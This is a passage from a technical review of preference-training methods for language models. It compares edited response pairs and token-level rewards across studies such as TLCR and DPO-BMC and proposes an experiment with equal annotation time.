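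| Changed | 6–8% | 12–13% |
| Deleted | 10–11% | 21–25% |
| New marks per 100 existing ones | 30–41 | 55–59 |

Annotators clearly often leave out marks, since reviewers added many even to their own work. Reviewers accepted most of a colleague's marks but deleted between a fifth and a quarter of them, about twice the rate for their own. They also accepted some marks passively. When Riley and colleagues planted false marks at random places, reviewers kept 13% of them unchanged in one language pair and 25% in the other, and one translator kept 79%.

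Omission doesn't fully explain the low agreement. If it did, agreement should have risen sharply once everyone had reviewed a set of marks, but the overlap between two annotators' marks, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.31–0.35 to 0.36–0.39. Translation errors are also more objective than likes and dislikes, so acceptance may well be lower for CH-Wang's highlights.

Some marks are wrong. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), a manual check of 108 error marks made by people found that 49 were correct and 31 were incorrect. The others were partly correct, in the wrong category or impossible to decide.

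Annotators agree more on serious faults. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports an overlap between human annotators of 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. This supports a cheaper protocol that CH-Wang and colleagues suggest but have not tried, in which annotators mark only the one or two passages they feel most strongly about. They also wonder whether annotators could skip giving reasons. In translation, *Error Span Annotation* (2024) found that a similar protocol, without error categories, took less time and gave results of comparable quality. Reasons may be harder to drop when collecting minimal edits, because the model that rewrites the passage would have to infer what was wrong with it.

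Asking only for the first wrong token also helps. Four people corrected the same 21 image descriptions for Yang and colleagues, and pairs of them chose exactly the same token 31% of the time, compared with 0.2% expected by chance. When they did, they agreed on the replacement in 69% of cases. Pairs chose tokens within four positions of each other 44% of the time, so in more than half of the comparisons they were still further apart than that.

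Repeating Riley's experiment on CH-Wang's data would test whether the variation between annotators' highlights is information or noise. Each annotator would review the others' highlights, mixed with some planted ones, and accept or reject each. If annotators accepted most of the real highlights and rejected most of the planted ones, that would support the idea that the variation is information.

### Whether the edited version is better

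Training on edited pairs assumes that the edited version is the better one. In *Automatic Quality Assessment for Speech Translation Using Joint ASR and MT Features* (2016), a professional translator reviewed 311 corrections by non-professionals and judged that 87% improved the translation.

Choices may have an error rate similar to that of edits. If every pair has one truly better response and annotators make mistakes independently, two annotators who agree 74% of the time must each be wrong on about 16% of pairs. The two error rates come from different tasks, and the assumption of a single right answer is doubtful for matters of taste, but the rates give no reason to think that amateurs' edits are much more reliable than choices.

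Models' choices are also noisy. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), four people checked 100 pairs of grammar corrections that model judges had compared. When the people reached a consensus, it matched the judges' verdict in 77% of the pairs on which the judges were unanimous and 58% of those on which they split two to one. Asking several judges and discarding split decisions therefore removes some of the noise. HelpSteer3 used a similar method, keeping the feedback of the three people who agreed most. Edits are harder to combine, because three editors produce three different texts.

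The same check suggests that smaller edits, which give the cleanest token labels, are not necessarily the ones people like best. When one correction was a freer rewrite and the other was not, people preferred the rewrite 83% of the time, though the sample was tiny, apparently a dozen pairs.

CH-Wang and colleagues did not measure whether each of their steps improved the answer. They acknowledge that the intermediate versions may be worse than the original, because a half-revised answer can be inconsistent in style or purpose. A simple and fairly inexpensive remedy is available. People who did not do the editing could compare the two versions without knowing which was the original, and the researchers could drop any pair in which the edit lost.

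### How a good edit can produce wrong token labels

Even when an edit improves the text, the labels derived from it can be wrong, because people asked to correct a text tend to change more than its errors. Kreutzer and colleagues found that participants changed more than twice as many words when correcting as they marked when marking errors. They left only 3 of 1,035 sentences untouched when correcting, compared with 273 of 1,042 when marking. *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (2021) reports that, for translations from Romanian and Estonian, deriving labels from edits also classified considerably more words as errors than marking the same texts directly did.

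Some of the difference is legitimate, since an editor can add a missing word but an annotator who only marks errors has nothing to highlight. *MLQE-PE* (2020), a collection of corrected translations, also labels the gaps between words, and marks a gap as bad if the translator inserted something there. In preference training, the inserted word gets a good label, but the original has no corresponding bad token.

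Editors also introduce their own style. In one example from CH-Wang and colleagues, Llama replaced a sentence about nacho toppings with two longer ones that mostly restate it, despite instructions to keep the length about the same. Human editors do this too. Yang and colleagues found that rewriting by hand raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the model, by 36% over the model's usual output, while correcting a token and letting the model continue raised it by less than 1%. Researchers could measure how much of the training gain comes from style by training a control model on pairs in which the editor rephrased passages that nobody disliked.

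Alignment adds errors of its own, especially when text moves. Suppose a response says "In 1969 Gagarin walked on the Moon", and the editor changes it to "Armstrong walked on the Moon in 1969". The only factual error is the name, but Levenshtein distance has no operation for moving a phrase. The cheapest alignment (ignoring capital letters) has a distance of 5, from two deletions, one substitution and two insertions:

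| Original | Correction | Token labels |
|---|---|---|
| In 1969 | – | "In" and "1969" bad |
| Gagarin | Armstrong | "Gagarin" bad, "Armstrong" good |
| walked on the Moon | walked on the Moon | neutral |
| – | in 1969 | "in" and "1969" good |

Four of the six good and bad labels concern the position of a correct date, so a loss that weights every edited token equally would put two-thirds of its weight on word order. If the editor had replaced only the name, the edit distance would have been 1 and both labels would have been right.

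Rewording causes the same problem, because a synonym counts as a substitution. *Automatic Quality Assessment for Speech Translation Using Joint ASR and MT Features* uses a more lenient aligner, which records synonyms, paraphrases and different forms of a word separately from ordinary substitutions. A training program could treat these rewordings as neutral and also look for deleted phrases that reappear elsewhere. But an automatic rule would sometimes hide a real correction, such as a change from "may" to "must" if a loose synonym list treats the two words as equivalent.

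To measure all these errors together, annotators could mark the faulty words in responses that an editor has also corrected. Researchers would then count how many of the words labeled bad from the edit were also marked by annotators, and how many marked words the labels miss. Because annotators overlook faults, several should mark each response and review one another's marks.

A label can also be wrong because of what comes before it. In the tournament draft, correcting the fourth round from 63 games to 62 also changed the total from 1,000 to 999, so the alignment labels both old numbers as bad. But the draft's rounds do add up to 1,000, so the old total was correct given the earlier error, and penalising it in that context teaches the model to add incorrectly.

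Researchers can test for this last kind of error without more annotation by replacing only the first wrong token, letting the model continue several times, and checking whether the later mistakes disappear. If the model usually reaches 999 after the 63 in the fourth round is changed to 62, only the 63 needed to be labeled as bad.

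## Whether the gain comes from the edited text or from the token labels

An edit can improve a response and still produce wrong token labels, so a method that uses both the edited text and the labels may improve only because of the text. Most published comparisons change the pairs and the loss together, so they don't separate the two effects.

Suppose training on independent pairs with a whole-response loss brings a model to 50 points, and training on edited pairs with a token-level loss brings it to 54. Separating the effect of the edited text from that of the token labels takes a third run, on edited pairs with a whole-response loss. If that run reaches 53, the edited text accounts for 3 of the 4 points gained. If it reaches 48, the edited text lowered the score by 2 points and the token labels raised it by 6. The literature has an example of each outcome.

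### Edited pairs in a reward model

Xu and colleagues gave Claude 2 the rejected response from each pair in an existing dataset and asked for minimal changes that would make it more helpful. The edited version replaced the original chosen response, so the number of pairs stayed the same. They trained a reward model on these pairs and then tuned LLaMA-7B with PPO, in which a model writes new responses and is trained on their reward scores.

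One model received a single reward for each response and another a reward for each token. Claude compared their answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model:

| Training | Win rate against Davinci003 |
|---|---|
| PPO on the original pairs | 46.5% ± 1.8 |
| PPO on edited pairs, one reward per response | 51.2% ± 1.8 |
| PPO on edited pairs, one reward per token | 51.6% ± 1.8 |

On these figures the edited text brings 4.7 points and the token rewards 0.4, which is far too little to distinguish from chance.

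The 4.7-point difference is also doubtful because Xu and colleagues didn't train the model in the top row. They took its score from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a test bed that uses language models in place of human annotators. Its judges were 13 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, whereas Xu and colleagues used Claude. Changing the judge can easily move a win rate by more than 4.7 points. In *AlpacaFarm*, one supervised model won 36.7% of comparisons with simulated judges and 44.3% with human ones, while ChatGPT's win rate fell from 61.4% to 52.9%.

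The labels also differed. *AlpacaFarm* flips a quarter of the simulated training choices at random to imitate inconsistent annotators. The edited pairs contain no such flips, so they may have done better just because their labels were cleaner. Cleaner labels would be a real advantage if human choices are equally noisy, but that advantage would not come from how closely the two texts match. Claude also both made the edits and judged the results, so it may have favoured answers in its own style.

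Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to the accuracy of the reward model, which picked the better response 85.2% of the time after training on edited pairs and 58.2% after training on the original ones. They don't specify whether the pairs in "the evaluation set" were edited or independent. The set is very unlikely to have used labels with the simulated noise, because if a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, even a reward model that predicts every true preference correctly will agree with only about 75% of them. The test pairs were therefore probably edited ones, or independent ones with cleaner labels. If they were edited, the comparison favours the reward model trained on edited pairs, because the other was not trained on any of Claude's revisions.

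### What the token rewards could learn

The 0.4 points say little about token labels, because this reward model never uses them. It scores a response by the average of its token rewards and trains on the difference between the two averages:

$$R(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(R(y_w) - R(y_l)\big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens. Xu and colleagues reason that the shared tokens cancel, so the loss acts only on the edited ones. This holds if the two responses have the same length and each shared token earns the same reward in both.

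Claude's edits often break the first condition. In one published example, an explanation of machine learning grows from 89 words to 138. Suppose the two versions share 80 words, each with a reward of 1. Those words contribute 80/89, or 0.90, to the original's average and 80/138, or 0.58, to the revision's. Training can then raise the revision's average relative to the original's by lowering the reward of words that the edit left unchanged.

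Because of the averaging, adding the same constant to every token's reward also raises both averages equally, so the loss cannot determine that constant. But PPO adds up the rewards over a response, so if an ordinary token happens to earn 0.05, a model gains 5 by writing 100 more of them. Xu and colleagues report no response lengths, so readers cannot check whether this happened.

They do report that PPO with token rewards reached its best performance in two hours instead of four. The four-hour run used ordinary PPO, so the edited pairs may also have contributed to the speedup.

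### Token rewards from a classifier

In *TLCR* (2024), short for token-level continuous reward, the labels do enter training. GPT-4 is given both responses of a pair from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, infers why annotators preferred the chosen one, and revises the rejected one with minimal changes. The tokens are labeled by Levenshtein alignment of the rejected response with its revision. A classifier then learns to predict, from the text so far, the probability $D$ that a token is good, with a target of 1 for good tokens, 0 for bad ones and 0.5 for neutral ones.

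During PPO, each token that the model writes earns

$$r_t = 2D_t - 1$$

A token with a $D$ of 0.9 has a reward of 0.8, one with 0.5 has a reward of 0, and one with 0.2 has a reward of −0.6. A simpler version uses fixed rewards of 1, −1 and 0, with 0 for any token on which the classifier's confidence is below 0.6. Tokens with a $D$ of 0.61 and 0.99 then both have a reward of 1, whereas their continuous rewards are 0.22 and 0.98.

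The table shows scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers to 80 two-turn questions on a scale of 1 to 10. Each score is an average over three training runs of Llama-2-7B.

| Training | MT-Bench |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.90 |
| DPO | 4.33 |
| FIGA | 4.35 |
| PPO, original pairs, one reward per response | 4.68 |
| PPO, edited pairs, one reward per response | 4.21 |
| PPO, edited pairs, fixed token rewards | 4.89 |
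| PPO, edited pairs, continuous token rewards | 5.04 |

Here, training on the edited pairs lowered the score by 0.47 when each response got a single reward. Fixed token rewards raised the score by 0.68, and continuous token rewards raised it by another 0.15. A GPT-4 judge might favour GPT-4's edits, but that can't explain the benefit of token rewards, because all three models in the last rows learned from the same edits.

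FIGA, which had beaten DPO by 2.2 points on its developers' own average, only matched it here.

In head-to-head comparisons on AlpacaEval, the model with continuous rewards beat PPO on the original pairs 77% of the time and the version with fixed rewards 61%. Neither these comparisons nor a human evaluation on 100 prompts included the model that learned from edited pairs with one reward per response. Only the MT-Bench scores therefore separate the effect of the edited text from that of the token labels, and they come without a measure of how much the three runs varied.

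The classifier needs both positive and negative rewards. Without negative rewards, the model wrote longer and longer responses because an extra token could raise the total reward but never lower it. It wrote shorter responses without positive rewards, since each extra token could then only lower the total or leave it unchanged. Both models drifted far from the starting model, and their text became much less predictable. Giving neutral tokens a reward of zero removes most of the incentive to write longer or shorter responses. It also sets the constant that the averaged rewards of Xu and colleagues leave undetermined.

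### Why the two results differ

With one reward per response, edited pairs raised a win rate by 4.7 points in Xu and colleagues' study but lowered a rating on a ten-point scale by 0.47 points in *TLCR*. The different baselines probably explain the conflicting results. *TLCR* compared two models that used the same dataset and training code and were scored by the same judge. Xu and colleagues compared their model with a published result that came from noisier labels and other judges. Their gain is also less than two standard errors of the difference, even before accounting for these mismatches.

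The choice of editor probably doesn't explain the gain. GPT-4's edits did worse than Claude 2's, even though only GPT-4 saw the chosen response before revising the rejected one.

The datasets may matter more. The *AlpacaFarm* responses come from a supervised version of the LLaMA model that PPO then trains, so Claude corrected the kind of mistake that model makes. Anthropic's responses came from other models. A reward model trained only on GPT-4's corrections of such responses may be good at telling a text from its revised version but bad at scoring new responses that differ in content, length and tone, which is what PPO requires.

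A reward for each token may suffer less from this, because the classifier scores a word in its context and does not rank two unrelated texts. One result fits this explanation. The reward model trained on the original choices gave an average score of 4.28 to the PPO model trained to maximize its scores, and 4.13 to the model trained with continuous token rewards, which had never used it. The model trained with fixed token rewards averaged 3.04. But nobody has tested the explanation directly, for example by measuring how well a reward model trained on edited pairs ranks independent ones.

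### All four combinations with DPO

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, ran the missing combination as well, a token-weighted loss on the original pairs. Their method is DPO-BMC, whose token rewards looked sharper than DPO's in the example about "descending order". GPT-4 revises the rejected response with the chosen one as a reference, and the revision replaces the chosen response. In the DPO loss, shared tokens keep a weight of 1, and an edited token to which the model currently gives probability $p$ has the weight

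$$w = 1 + \min\left(\frac{1}{p},\, \delta\right)$$

The cap $\delta$ was between 2 and 3. With a cap of 3, an edited token with a probability of 0.8 has a weight of 2.25, and one with a probability below one third has a weight of 4. The weights change with the model's confidence during training, but no gradient flows through them.

Unlikely good tokens get more weight because the model has more to learn from them. Weighting unlikely bad tokens concentrates the penalty where a passage goes wrong. Jiang and colleagues found that the first token of a wrong passage tends to have a low probability and the tokens after it a high one, because they follow naturally from the first. FIGA does the opposite and penalises only bad tokens to which the model gives a high probability. Without that filter, FIGA's penalty ruined the model, but here the cap and DPO's fading gradient both limit the damage.

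The question-answering and mathematics columns show average accuracy for Llama-2-7B. The other columns show win rates for Llama-3-8B, including those on a version of AlpacaEval 2 that corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Training | Questions | Mathematics | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs, plain DPO | 61.3 | 48.3 | 16.0 | 14.8 | 17.6 |
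| Original pairs, token weights | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 | 15.2 | 17.9 |
| Edited pairs, plain DPO | 63.4 | 49.1 | 20.6 | 14.4 | 16.8 |
| Edited pairs, token weights | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 | 16.8 | 18.1 |

Edited pairs and token weights each help on question answering and mathematics, and the edited pairs help somewhat more. This is the clearest evidence that the edited text helps by itself. GPT-4's knowledge can't explain the gain, because the original chosen response on these tasks was already the known correct answer. GPT-4 only rewrote the model's attempt to agree with that answer, which plain DPO also used.

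On open-ended prompts, the benefit of edited pairs depends on whether the win rate is corrected for length. Plain DPO on edited pairs produced answers about a quarter shorter. Their length-corrected win rate was 4.6 points higher, but their raw win rate and Arena-Hard score were slightly lower. With Mistral-7B, edited pairs raised all three measures, though the raw win rate rose by only half a point.

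The token weights improved the scores in every column, on both kinds of pair. Some of the gain may come from the search for settings. Jiang and colleagues tried several values of $\beta$ for each loss and reported the best result, which deals with the usual worry that token weights only have the same effect as a larger $\beta$. But they also tried five values of $\delta$ for the weighted loss, so its best score was picked from five times as many settings. The table has no error margins, and the half-point gains in mathematics could easily be luck.

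The weights also helped on the original pairs, which weakens the case for crediting the edit labels. Labels from two separately written texts give little information about what was wrong, so the formula there mostly favours tokens to which the model assigns low probability. The weights added 1.7 points on questions with edited pairs and 1.2 with the original pairs, so the edit labels themselves may account for only the half-point difference. The difference is larger for raw AlpacaEval 2 win rates, at 2.0 points.

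### Closeness alone is not enough

Two further baselines help isolate what an edit contributes. In one, the supervised model continued the beginning of the chosen response, and the continuation served as the rejected response. The two texts therefore shared an opening, but neither was a correction of the other. Accuracy on questions was 60.9%, slightly below plain DPO on the original pairs, so similarity alone evidently doesn't help.

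In the other, a language model scored every token in the original pairs for how much it improved or harmed the response, and DPO used the scores as weights. This reached 61.5% on questions and 48.2% on mathematics, almost the same as plain DPO. FIGA's ablations gave a similar result when ChatGPT picked the good tokens.

The edits were far from minimal, though. Jiang and colleagues sorted the instruction-following data into six groups by edit distance. Even in the closest group, the distance between an edited response and its original was 0.45 on a scale where 1 means nothing matches. Smaller edits didn't give better results either. Plain DPO on the edited pairs had a length-corrected win rate of 10.8% in that group and 14.3% in the fourth, where the distance was 0.61.

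Jiang and colleagues also ran FIGA on question answering and mathematics, where it scored about 3 points below supervised fine-tuning on both. This seems to agree with the poor results in the RLMEC study, but the FIGA loss they list has no filter on unlikely bad tokens. If they ran it in that form, they tested a version that Guo and colleagues had already found harmful.

### The separable results together

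The table below includes two studies of weighted DPO discussed earlier, and higher scores are better throughout. "Original" means independent pairs, except in the study by Lai and colleagues, where the comparison pairs are free rewrites by the same editor.

| Work | Measure | Original pairs, whole-response loss | Edited pairs, whole-response loss | Edited pairs, token-level loss | Change from pairs | Change from loss |
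|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Win rate, % | 46.5 | 51.2 | 51.6 | +4.7 | +0.4 |
| *TLCR* | MT-Bench, 1 to 10 | 4.68 | 4.21 | 5.04 | −0.47 | +0.83 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Accuracy on questions, % | 61.3 | 63.4 | 65.1 | +2.1 | +1.7 |
| Lai and colleagues | Free of sycophancy, % | 84.1 | 86.8 | 92.3 | +2.7 | +5.5 |
| Yu and colleagues | Free of hallucination, % | – | 42.5 | 44.5 | – | +2.0 |

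The token-level loss does better on the same edited pairs in all five rows. Two of the leads could be due to chance, and the row for Xu and colleagues barely tests token labels. Part of the 5.5 points may come from one-sided weights raising the probability of the shared opening. Still, the five results point in the same direction across different tasks and training methods, so treating tokens differently probably provides some gain beyond that from the edited text.

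The evidence for edited pairs by themselves is more mixed. They helped in both studies that used DPO. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, asking for minimal edits instead of free rewrites improved results with all eight losses tested, by 1.1 to 5.0 points. With a reward model and PPO, edited pairs hurt performance in the only comparison that trained its own baseline. With human annotation, CH-Wang and colleagues also got better results from edited pairs than from choices without any token labels, but the starting model and the loss differed too.

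The half-point difference in DPO-BMC agrees with Lai and colleagues' finding that token weights help more on closer pairs. But the extra benefit they found was only three responses out of 182, so both results are too small to rely on.

### An experiment with equal annotation time

None of these studies accounts for the work needed to produce the edits. The three that replaced the chosen response with an edit all started from pairs that a person or model had already judged, and in two of them the editor also read the preferred response. The edited pairs therefore used all the information in the original choices and more. Access to the chosen response improved results in Jiang and colleagues' study, where hiding it from the editor lowered the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.4% to 19.8%.

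The extra cost is small for a team that already has a set of choices and uses a model to do the editing. GPT-4 edits for instruction following cost Jiang and colleagues about 1.4 cents each, while a human choice in *AlpacaFarm* cost about 30 cents. Deciding what to ask people to do is harder when there are no data yet.

To answer this question, researchers would start with one model and one set of prompts and divide the same number of paid hours between two groups of annotators. One group would choose between two of the model's responses, and the other would correct a single response without seeing an alternative. A hundred hours would yield about 860 choices at the 419 seconds CH-Wang and colleagues recorded, or about 500 edits at the average of 711 seconds for rewriting an image description. Those times come from different tasks, so researchers would have to run a pilot to measure both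 on the same prompts.

The researchers would then train four models, one for each combination of pair set (choices or edits) and loss (whole-response or token-weighted). Each model should get the same number of tuning attempts and several training runs. Suppose the models trained on choices score $a$ with the whole-response loss and $b$ with the token-weighted loss, and the models trained on edits score $c$ and $d$ with the same two losses. Then $c - a$ is the benefit of editing alone, and $d - c$ is what token weights add to it. The difference $(d-c)-(b-a)$ is positive if the weights help more with labels from real edits than with labels from two unrelated texts.

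Two additional models would make the result easier to interpret:

- One would train on the edits with the higher weights moved to randomly chosen tokens. If it did as well as the model with the correct labels, the location of the labels would not matter.
- The other would use each edited text as the chosen response and an unrelated response from the same model as the rejected one. If it matched plain training on edited pairs, the benefit would come from having a better text to learn from, and the closeness of the two versions would be irrelevant.

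People who did no editing should judge the answers, and lengths should be recorded so that a shorter style isn't mistaken for better content or the reverse. The test also has to be much larger than usual. With 805 prompts, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 2.5 points, larger than most of the effects in the table. Reducing it to 1 point takes about 5,000 prompts for each model, and measuring $(d-c)-(b-a)$ with the same precision takes about 10,000.
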